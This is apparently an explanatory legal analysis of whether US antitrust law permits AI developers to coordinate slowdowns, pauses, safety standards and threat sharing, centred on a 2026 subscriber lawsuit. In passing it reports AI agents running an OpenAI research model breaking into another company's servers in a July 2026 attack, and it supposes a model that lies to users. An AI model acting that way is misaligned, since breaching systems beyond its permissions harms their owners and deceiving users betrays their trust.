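The argument can also work when one company's accident would ruin business for all of them. Suppose ten companies offer balloon rides in the same valley and each earns $1 million a year. A crash by any of them would scare off all customers for a year. An inspection costs $15,000 per company and reduces that company's chance of a crash by one percentage point. This saves the company only $10,000 on average, so it won't pay for an inspection on its own. If all ten agree to inspect, each spends $15,000 and saves about $100,000, because each inspection protects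 all ten companies' earnings. Customers are also more likely to have balloon rides next year.

The companies would have to prove that the danger to their market was real. The NCAA had claimed since 1951 that live television threatened attendance at football games, and its early studies tended to support this. When it used the same argument to defend its television rules three decades later, the trial judge found that the evidence did not support the claim. AI developers who say that a disaster would destroy demand for everyone's models would also need current evidence.

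### Harm to people who are not customers

The product-quality argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would not be customers of the company that caused the harm. Suppose an agreement to delay a model costs the model's customers $1 billion in lost use and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, $200 million of it to those customers. The public as a whole gains $4 billion. But a court that counts only the effect on customers would find a net loss of $800 million and reject the agreement.

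One reply is that a large enough catastrophe would also harm customers. In this example, the delay would benefit customers overall if they would otherwise have suffered more than a fifth of the harm. And if an AI system killed most people, there would be no market left to protect. Taken literally, this is the balloon companies' argument on a much larger scale.

A court would probably still resist the argument that a lower risk of catastrophe makes the product better. People face the danger whether or not they subscribe, so the lower risk isn't really a feature of the product they pay for. The developers would also need to prove a probability that experts dispute. Most importantly, the Supreme Court made no exception for public safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, even though bad engineering also endangers people who never hired an engineer, such as most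 of those on a bridge when it collapses.

### When carmakers cooperated on smog

If companies compete on safety, an agreement between them can also remove their reason to improve it. The US government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, which caused about 60% of the country's air pollution, according to Time's *Autos*. In 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using that cooperation to delay the devices, starting as early as 1953.

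The district court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (affirmed 1970) describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them. The arrangement included a 1955 agreement to license patents to each other. Sharing patents lets every company use the best device, but a company gains little by inventing first if it knows its rivals will get the invention. And if no company fits a better device, regulators have less evidence that one is feasible.

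Nobody proved the charge in court. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and the companies settled the civil case without admitting liability. According to a ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs in the private suits that followed conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the appeal (1976) says the court dismissed the claims of 22 states and many others. The case therefore shows how joint work on safety could slow progress on safety, but it is weak evidence that this happened.

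The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards (*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1982). AI developers might want to do both in the name of safety. Their agreement would be easier to defend if it set only a minimum standard and left each company free to exceed it, because the companies would still have a reason to compete on safety.

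### How antitrust experts disagree now

*AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, surveyed antitrust experts on how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. It did not attribute individual answers. One contributor objected to letting courts offset harm to competition with benefits of another kind. The contributor said that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out, that agencies lack the expertise to do it, and that accepting safety as a justification could lead courts to accept whatever other social goals were in fashion.

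Others thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, though one of them warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

The two sides may be thinking of different agreements. A shared test that helps customers recognise a safer model benefits competition, so a court could approve it without deciding whether public safety counts as a justification. The disagreement matters for an agreement that leaves customers worse off to protect everyone else. If *Professional Engineers* bars courts from weighing public safety against harm to competition, the developers would lose even if they could prove that the agreement saved lives.

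## Would a joint slowdown or pause in AI development be illegal?

No court has ruled on an agreement between AI developers to slow down or pause. The subscribers' suit of September 2026 raises the question, but the latest order in it was a procedural one in November, when a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI, one of the defendants, separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Lawyers have to predict the answer from older cases about other industries.

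Suppose the four leading frontier developers sign a contract not to start any training run above a set amount of computing power for six months. A developer may start sooner if outside evaluators certify its safeguards. No exemption protects them, and the Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for one as "moat-digging", according to Law360. This pause would probably be illegal under current law, but the developers would have some serious arguments, and a different design could improve their chances considerably.

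The hypothetical is stricter than the pacing Amodei has proposed, and in his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause is still the clearest test of the law. The signed contract also shows that the companies have an agreement, which is much harder to determine when companies only make similar public statements.

### Would a court apply the per se rule?

The subscribers' best argument is that the contract only commits the four competitors to building fewer large models than they otherwise would, and they make nothing together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treats the contract like other agreements to limit output, the per se rule applies and the judge will not hear evidence about AI risk.

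The developers could reply that a training run isn't a product. They would all keep selling their current models at their own prices, and they could still release anything they had already trained and improve their models with smaller runs. But a developer that can't start large runs will end up with fewer new models to sell.

The developers could also argue that courts have never seen an agreement like this one. Felstead (2025) reads the college football case as leaving room for an exception when judges have little experience with an arrangement, but the Supreme Court expressly said that inexperience was not its reason there. The Court relied instead on the fact that a sports league needs some agreement among its members. That reasoning doesn't fit AI well, because the four developers already sell frontier models without an agreement.

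A better approach would be to make the pause part of a wider joint project, so that it counts as an ancillary restraint. Holland & Knight compare a promise between companies to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company decides its own development timeline. A court would view the second agreement much more favorably, but it doesn't include a pause.

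Combining a pause with joint research would work only if the research needed the pause. In 2026 the attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia told the federal agencies that a restraint is not ancillary merely because it accompanies a lawful project, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. If developers lent each other unreleased models for testing, for example, they would need a rule against using what they learned to train their own models, but they could follow it without stopping all large training runs.

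Holland & Knight call the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason "outcome-determinative" for pacing agreements, and think hardly any safety justification could save an agreement that a court classifies as naked. Felstead agrees that the per se rule is a serious danger, but he doubts that escaping it would be enough, because a court might reject safety as a justification under the rule of reason too. Holland & Knight look mainly at whether there is real joint research around the restraint, whereas Felstead looks at how firmly the developers commit themselves and what triggers the pause.

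The subscribers have the stronger case for the per se rule. The developers' best argument against it is that the evaluators tie the restraint to something other than sales. A judge might also hesitate to decide such a novel and important case without hearing why the developers made the agreement.

### Could the subscribers prove harm to competition?

Under the rule of reason, the subscribers must first show that the pause harms competition in some market. They might define that market as paid AI assistants, business access to frontier models, or research on the next generation of models. The developers would want a broader market that includes free tools and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The market's boundary may matter less than usual because this agreement is between competitors.

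The subscribers are unlikely to have trouble showing that the developers have market power. The guidelines that the federal agencies withdrew in December 2024 presumed that a collaboration was lawful under the rule of reason if its members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. In *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF calls for restoring that presumption, but four leading developers would probably exceed 20% in any of the subscribers' markets. The presumption also did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, as the research centre ICLE notes.

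The developers could argue that their lead is fragile. The law firm WSGR says courts are increasingly aware that new technology can suddenly disrupt even the strongest companies. For example, the Justice Department's 2020 complaint about Google's search agreements did not mention AI, but the court's opinion four years later devoted a section to it. WSGR thinks this awareness may make judges more cautious about predictions of future harm.

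But this argument would undercut the case for the pause. If other companies can train equally powerful models within six months, customers lose little from the pause, but it also does little for safety. Anthropic has warned, in an essay that Felstead quotes, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. If nobody else can catch up, the pause does more for safety but leaves customers without an alternative.

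The most direct harm is slower innovation. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers already argue that companies harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would dictate. The subscribers could use the industry's own warnings about rapid progress to show how large the harm is. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month delay is one and a half doublings, so customers would be waiting for models that can handle tasks nearly three times as long.

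That figure probably overstates the loss. Developers can still make progress with smaller runs, and a large run that starts later may use better methods and produce a better model. A model that can handle tasks three times as long also isn't necessarily three times as useful to subscribers.

The harm would also be delayed. If a developer had planned to start a training run in January and release the model in July, a six-month pause would move the start to July and the release to the following January. Subscribers would lose six months of the new model, starting when the pause ends. A suit filed in March could ask a court to stop the pause, but nobody could yet measure the damages.

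The court must also ask what each developer would have done without the agreement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). If Anthropic had made the same decision in the hypothetical, the agreement would account for at most about 20 of the 26 weeks of its pause.

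### Could the developers justify the pause?

If the subscribers prove harm, the developers must point to a benefit to competition. The certification helps them, because customers who can't judge a model's safety would learn which developers had passed. The halt in training is harder to defend, because it gives customers nothing better in the meantime and the engineers' case makes it very hard to argue that competition itself is too dangerous.

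Felstead sees a possible way around that case. A court might be more lenient towards a pause that outsiders monitor and that depends on test results, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. This argument may persuade a judge that the danger is unusual, but it doesn't explain how the pause helps competition.

The subscribers would then look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same benefit, and could suggest that each developer hire evaluators and decide alone when to train. They could also point out that developers sometimes hold back on their own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary decisions to pause the testing and release of certain models.

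The developers would answer that competition limits how long anyone will hold back alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, provides some evidence for this. It reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. If the company thinks 60 days is the right minimum, fear of falling behind competitors is a plausible reason for it to wait only 14. The subscribers could reply that the developers should then go to Congress. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers say they don't object to that.

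The hypothetical contract is also flawed because it lets a developer resume training after six months even if its safeguards have not been certified. The developers could argue that the time limit keeps the restraint short, but it makes the pause look less like a safety measure, since an unsafe developer can also resume training after a longer wait.

### How the design of the pause changes the risk

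Changing the contract can make it more or less like a naked restraint. No court has ruled on any of these versions, so the ratings are estimates.

| Version | How a court would probably treat it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, or until evaluators certify safeguards | Per se rule more likely than rule of reason | High |
| Six months with no safety test | Per se rule | Very high |
| All pause when any developer's model fails a test | Could go either way | High |
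| One shared auditor, and all pause after any failure | Could go either way, with a better chance of the rule of reason | Medium to high |
| One shared auditor, and each pauses only after its own failure | Rule of reason | Medium |
| Common standard that each developer applies alone | Rule of reason | Low to medium |
| Limit on release but not on training | Per se rule more likely than rule of reason | High, with harm that is easier to prove |
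| Each developer decides alone to pause | No agreement, so section 1 does not apply | Low |
| A statute requires the pause | Compliance is not a conspiracy | Very low |

**No safety test.** Without the evaluators, the developers would only be agreeing to do less for six months. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published a letter calling on developers to pause training for that long. Felstead notes that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but that no developer paused. If developers had agreed with each other to pause, they would have struggled to show that the agreement was not a naked restraint. An agreement on prices would be just as risky. Felstead's earlier paper gives the example of developers that agree not to undercut each other so that they can keep paying for safety research. A court could condemn this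 as price fixing whatever the reason.

**A failed test.** Alaga and Schuett proposed a more targeted scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead summarises in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
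4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

This scheme restricts output only when someone has found a danger, so it is easier to justify than a pause on fixed dates. But in the third step a developer may have to stop even though its own models have passed every test. A developer that has fallen behind also might not mind failing a test if the failure stops the leader too. Felstead thinks such a contract carries considerable risk under the per se rule. The developers could reduce the risk by dropping the third step, so that each pauses only after its own failure, but they would lose much of the coordination that the scheme is meant to provide.

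**One shared auditor.** Alaga and Schuett also considered a version in which the developers make no contract with each other, but each signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Felstead finds this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. He thinks the developers would then have a "colourable argument" for the rule of reason. But a court would soon see past the separate contracts, since one company's failure still stops another company's work. The auditor must also be careful about what it passes on, because developers who learn that a rival's unreleased model has failed a test also learn something about that rival's plans.

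The developers could instead agree on a common standard for what a safe model must withstand, and leave each company to run the tests and choose its own dates. Holland & Knight describe a possible "capability checkpoint", under which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would need specified safety certifications before its developer goes further. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought that a standard-setting organisation might be able to address safety concerns under existing law. The antitrust risk rises if the standard is so strict that no developer can meet it for six months, because it then works as a pause.

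Signatories of the White House AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how the companies monitor their models and do not set a pace for development.

**A limit on release** would let developers keep training but require them to hold back finished models, which would preserve some competition in research. But because the withheld product would already exist, subscribers could more easily show what they had lost and when. The limit would also not address dangers that arise before release. Holland & Knight reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents involved in the test were running an internal OpenAI research model. A ban on releasing that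 model would not have stopped OpenAI from testing it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover a developer that pauses on its own, but Felstead points out that this kind of pause achieves the least. Outsiders may also be unable to confirm that it happened. Tech Trenches complains, for example, that only Anthropic knows the original and new start dates for the training run it delayed.

Developers could fix this with firm commitments, notices to each other, verification and penalties for cheating. But as Felstead observes, these features also prove that an agreement exists and show what its terms are. A better-designed pause would therefore be easier for plaintiffs to challenge.

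A promise that one company makes alone can also become an agreement later. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead argues in an earlier paper that OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. The charter says OpenAI would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements", and one of those could be an unlawful restraint.

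**A legal requirement.** Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. It could, for example, require frontier developers to stop whenever their models crossed a dangerous threshold. But it would shield them from antitrust liability only for what it required. If Congress imposed a 60-day wait and the developers agreed among themselves to wait 90 days, they would have to defend the extra 30 days like any other private agreement.

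## Did the AI companies' public statements of 2026 amount to an illegal agreement?

On the same day in September 2026, the leaders of four competing companies spoke in favour of pacing AI development. Four subscribers claim that those statements, together with private talks, were an illegal agreement. Nobody has produced a signed contract to slow development, and the public statements probably don't prove an agreement, because none of the leaders named a limit on training or a date for releasing a model. But the statements may be enough to get the subscribers access to the companies' internal documents, which could settle the question.

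### What counts as an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If the owners meet and settle on a price, they have an express agreement. If they never discuss prices, but one owner sends the other a list of planned prices every Sunday and both change their prices together on Monday, a court can infer an agreement. But if one owner raises the price and the other sees it and decides to match it, they have no agreement, even if drivers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

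The Supreme Court described this mutual watching as "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette makers. A court could hardly order a company to ignore what its rivals do. By the same logic, an AI developer that learns a competitor has delayed a training run may decide to delay its own.

Plaintiffs therefore need more than similar behaviour. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies were staying out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. To avoid dismissal, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just possible. They usually point to "plus factors", such as a market with few sellers, meetings between competitors, or moves that would make no sense for a company acting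 alone.

Whether companies acted at the same time often matters in these cases. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed a case against twelve makers of containerboard, the material used in cardboard boxes, to go ahead. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), the judge was struck by price rises that closely followed public announcements, including an increase of $50 a ton on the same day after two and a half years without one. But a federal judge in Missouri dismissed a case against companies that manage drug benefits, which had adopted similar practices at different times and in different circumstances, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge dismisses antitrust class against CVS, major PBMs*.

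### Agreeing in public

Competitors can make an illegal agreement without a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator in Texas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew the others had received it. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that knowing of the plan and taking part in it was enough to establish an illegal agreement.

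A public statement can work like that letter. In 2004 Valassis, one of the two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call how it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. But companies also have good reasons to discuss their plans publicly, since investors and customers want to know them.

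A pledge to slow down if others verifiably do the same comes close to an illegal agreement. In the earlier game, each developer gets 3 if both slow and 1 if both race. Suppose A promises to do whatever B does, and B believes it. B can no longer race while A slows, so it gets 3 by slowing or 1 by racing, and it slows. A's promise has the same effect as an agreement, although B never promised anything. A cement maker could use the same kind of promise to keep prices high.

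If a rival merely reads a company's pledge and reacts, the law treats the pledge as the company's own decision. If the rival answers with a matching pledge, a court could see an exchange of promises. The word "verifiably" adds to the risk, because verification may require developers to share private information, directly or through an evaluator. Training runs are harder for rivals to observe than the prices on petrol station signs.

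Two recent cases about hotel software, compared in Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, show why that matters. Casino hotels in Atlantic City allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program and accepted its recommended room rates about 90% of the time. In July 2026 a federal appeals court found that the hotels could plausibly have agreed on rates without speaking to each other. Less than a year earlier, the appeals court whose region includes California had ruled for Las Vegas hotels that used the same software. Mondaq attributes the different results to the facts alleged, particularly the use of competitors' private data. An evaluator who passed one developer's training plans to another would make the developers' position more like that of the Atlantic City hotels.

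### What the subscribers claim

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are in Florida and California, and CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they want to represent paid subscribers to these services nationwide.

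The plaintiffs' only claim is that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and an order ending the agreement. They object that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News quotes them. This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. Stan notes that they do not say the safety concerns are fake.

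The subscribers rely on this sequence of events, most of which Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, sets out:

- In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and, according to The Indian Express, asked for government support for a global slowdown of automated AI development. The subscribers say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then.
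- On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for limits on the pace of progress. Within about an hour Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.
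- On 14 September, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption.
- On 15 September, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks.

The subscribers say the companies made their agreement in public. According to Stan, they cite only executives' public statements and press reports, not internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent.

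### Did the companies agree to slow down?

The subscribers can compare Amodei's essay to the cinema operator's letter. He proposed a joint plan to named competitors, or at least to a group small enough that everyone knew who was in it, and their leaders publicly welcomed it within hours. Courts sometimes accept a public document as direct evidence of an agreement. In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let students proceed with a case against 32 colleges that had allegedly agreed not to compete for applicants admitted early. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed* reports that she treated a joint statement as direct evidence of the agreement, and that the behaviour of colleges not party to the statement supported the claim that they had joined the agreement.

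But the colleges that joined that statement promised to honour commitments students had made to other colleges. In their July statement, as described in the press, the AI employees made no comparable promise. They described a problem and asked governments to help with it.

The replies to Amodei's essay are also weaker evidence of an agreement than they first appear. Musk endorsed an opinion. Altman committed only to embedded evaluators, which a developer can accept without slowing its training. Hassabis wanted a standards body, which might not set limits on pace. If OpenAI had started its largest ever training run on 13 September, it would have looked hypocritical, but it would not clearly have broken any promise. The cinema operator, by contrast, had asked for specific prices, so anyone could tell whether a distributor had complied.

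Altman's remark about the exemption should also be read in context. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes it at more length. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, then said OpenAI did not need to wait to "begin the work of providing this confidence". That sounds more like safety assurance than a slowdown. In *Twombly*, the customers had quoted part of a telephone executive's public remarks, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge could read the full articles containing those remarks. The AI companies can ask the judge in their case to do the same.

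Amodei's waiver request could support either side. It may show that he knew the plan was risky, but it may also show that he was waiting for an answer before acting. Lehane's account is more damaging because it describes private talks that began before the essay. The talks help the three companies' defence if they covered only testing methods and a standards body, but if the companies compared training schedules, the subscribers would have much of what they need to prove an agreement. We can't tell from the public statements which of these happened.

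The case against SpaceXAI is weaker. Lehane did not name the company as a participant in the talks, and the main evidence in the sequence of public statements is Musk's post. Musk might simply have shared a competitor's view.

All four companies can also say that they reached similar views independently. The July attack on Hugging Face gave every developer a reason to worry about its own agents, and a shared shock can produce similar reactions without an agreement. The containerboard makers made a similar defence, blaming the pandemic and rising costs, but the judge did not find that explanation obvious enough to end the case early. The defence might work better for the AI companies, because the subscribers could not point to a parallel slowdown when they sued.

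Without direct evidence of an agreement, that gap could defeat the AI subscribers' case. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed claims against makers of cement additives partly because the buyers had not shown parallel conduct by the American defendants, as A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) explains. The subscribers therefore depend heavily on persuading the judge that the statements themselves are the agreement. Anthropic's announcement in late November that it would delay training its next flagship model gives them one actual delay to cite. They would need similar delays at other companies, or documents connecting Anthropic's decision to its rivals, to make that delay look like part of a joint plan.

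### What have subscribers lost?

Even if the companies agreed to slow down and that agreement was unlawful, the subscribers can recover damages only for a loss it caused them. The subscribers call this loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge", because the price stays the same while the improvements they pay for slow down.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and the agreement delays a better model from January to April. If competition would have cut the price of the older model to $17 once the better one arrived, each subscriber overpays by $3 a month for three months. For 10 million subscribers that is $90 million, or $270 million after the damages are tripled. But the subscribers would have to prove that without the agreement the better model would have come out in January and the older one's price would have fallen to $17, which is hard because both are hypothetical.

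The plaintiffs also sued early. Levine reports that they concede the alleged slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale, because development takes months. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. That argument may be enough to seek an injunction, since the Clayton Act lets a court act against a threatened loss, but it is a poor basis for damages.

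The drug-benefit case was simpler in this respect, because a price increase that customers have paid is much easier to measure than an improvement they never received. Each buyer claimed to have paid more than they otherwise would have, and the judge accepted this as an adequate claim of injury before dismissing the case for other reasons. *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices* reports a similar claim by some ChatGPT subscribers, who say Microsoft inflated their subscription prices by restricting OpenAI's supply of computing power.

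### Joint appeals to the government

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals or customers. Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1961, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this, whatever the railroads' motives.

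The doctrine should protect the July request for government support, Amodei's request for a waiver, and any joint campaign for a law that slows everyone down, including the meetings where the companies plan that campaign. The subscribers accept much of this, since they say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation.

The antitrust protection for petitioning the government would not cover a private slowdown that the companies adopt while they wait for Congress. The Washington lawyers who boycotted new cases argued that it covered them because they were seeking a city law to raise their fees. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the lawyers had restrained trade to get the law. AI developers that agreed to stop training until Congress acted would be in much the same position.

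A private standards body would not automatically protect AI developers from antitrust liability either. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a private association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. Many local governments copied the association's code into law, so the steel makers argued that they had been trying to influence governments. The Court rejected that defense. If AI developers used Hassabis's proposed body to set limits on each other, they could not defend themselves by saying they hoped a government would later adopt those limits.

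In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court said a trial judge could admit evidence of protected lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct. The subscribers may therefore be able to cite Amodei's waiver request as evidence, even though making the request was lawful.

### The case so far, and the FTC's inquiry

The dispute up to December 2026 has mostly been about procedure, and no reported ruling has decided whether the companies made an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and move to arbitration, a private process in which customers usually have to bring their claims one by one. The subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and in November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's part of the case. In early October the court's calendar listed a first case conference before Magistrate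 Judge Nathanael Cousins for 23 December.

On 12 November, another group of plaintiffs, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court. The nonprofits argue that the companies are endangering public health, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Obeying such an order would not be a conspiracy, just as obeying a statute would not be.

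On 30 September 2026 Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety that began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and therefore before Amodei's essay. That description doesn't suggest an antitrust case, and the FTC also enforces consumer protection law, but the agency can widen an inquiry without announcing it. If the FTC did pursue the September statements, it could treat the essay as an invitation to collude, as it did in the Valassis case, and would not need to prove that anyone had accepted.

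## Which kinds of safety cooperation are already lawful?

The subscribers' suit is about the pace of AI development. Developers can also cooperate on safety while each sets its own pace, and most such cooperation is probably lawful already. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested in September 2026 that existing law can accommodate it. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

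The table lists four kinds of cooperation, each of which a single change could make dangerous.

| Cooperation | Why the risk is low | Change that would make it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats, vulnerabilities and incidents | Technical warnings don't help rivals coordinate their prices or products | Adding release dates |
| Joint safety research | It produces knowledge that no company might have paid for alone | Agreeing to stop separate research |
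| Common tests and standards | Buyers can compare models, and each developer decides what to sell | Turning the standard into a limit on output |
| Pooled evaluators or computing power | Developers can afford more testing | Shutting out a rival that needs the pool |

### Sharing threats, vulnerabilities and incidents

Suppose a developer finds that a string of odd characters bypasses its model's safeguards, and it warns its rivals so that they can check their own models. The warning contains nothing about the developer's future prices or releases. If the developer adds that it is holding back its next model until June to fix the flaw, it gives its rivals a date they don't need for fixing their own models, and they learn that they needn't hurry their releases before then.

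In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, because some companies' lawyers had advised against sharing it. The agencies wrote that sharing information about cyber threats was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition" (quoted in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, 2024), mainly because such information is usually very technical and unlike prices or business plans. They also warned companies not to use the sharing as "a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition", according to the National Law Review.

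The statement only describes how the two agencies see the law. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that it did not give companies the protection from liability that many of them had wanted most. The statement also predates modern AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues that it covers information like threat signatures and IP addresses but not flaws specific to AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.

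The agencies' reasoning applies well to sharing information about a jailbreak, which is just as technical as a virus signature. It applies less well when a developer warns that its unreleased model can now design a dangerous pathogen, because rivals also learn how far the developer's research has advanced.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection. Under it, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other deal with a cybersecurity threat, which protects them from private plaintiffs as well as the agencies. The Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", so it wouldn't protect the developer that told its rivals about its plans for June.

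The Act covers threats to computer systems and the information on them. If hackers try to steal a model, its developer can warn other developers under the Act. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would probably count as a threat too. But if a developer finds in testing that its model lies to users, the Act probably doesn't apply, because nobody's system is under attack.

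The Act's future has also been uncertain since its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has renewed it only for short periods, as part of temporary spending laws, and the latest extension runs through 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants to add a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not agreed to it by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

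The uncertainty offers some evidence on whether legal risk deters cooperation. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about threats. He told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in how companies share, but that the doubt may have discouraged new organisations from starting. If AI developers behave the same way, legal doubt would be more likely to prevent new exchanges than to stop existing ones.

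AI developers already have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading American AI companies founded in July 2023. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had voluntarily agreed to share safety information with each other. Their lawyers presumably thought the antitrust risk acceptable, although the 2014 statement did not mention AI models. But Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't judge how well the forum keeps commercial plans out of the exchange.

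### Cooperation against model copying

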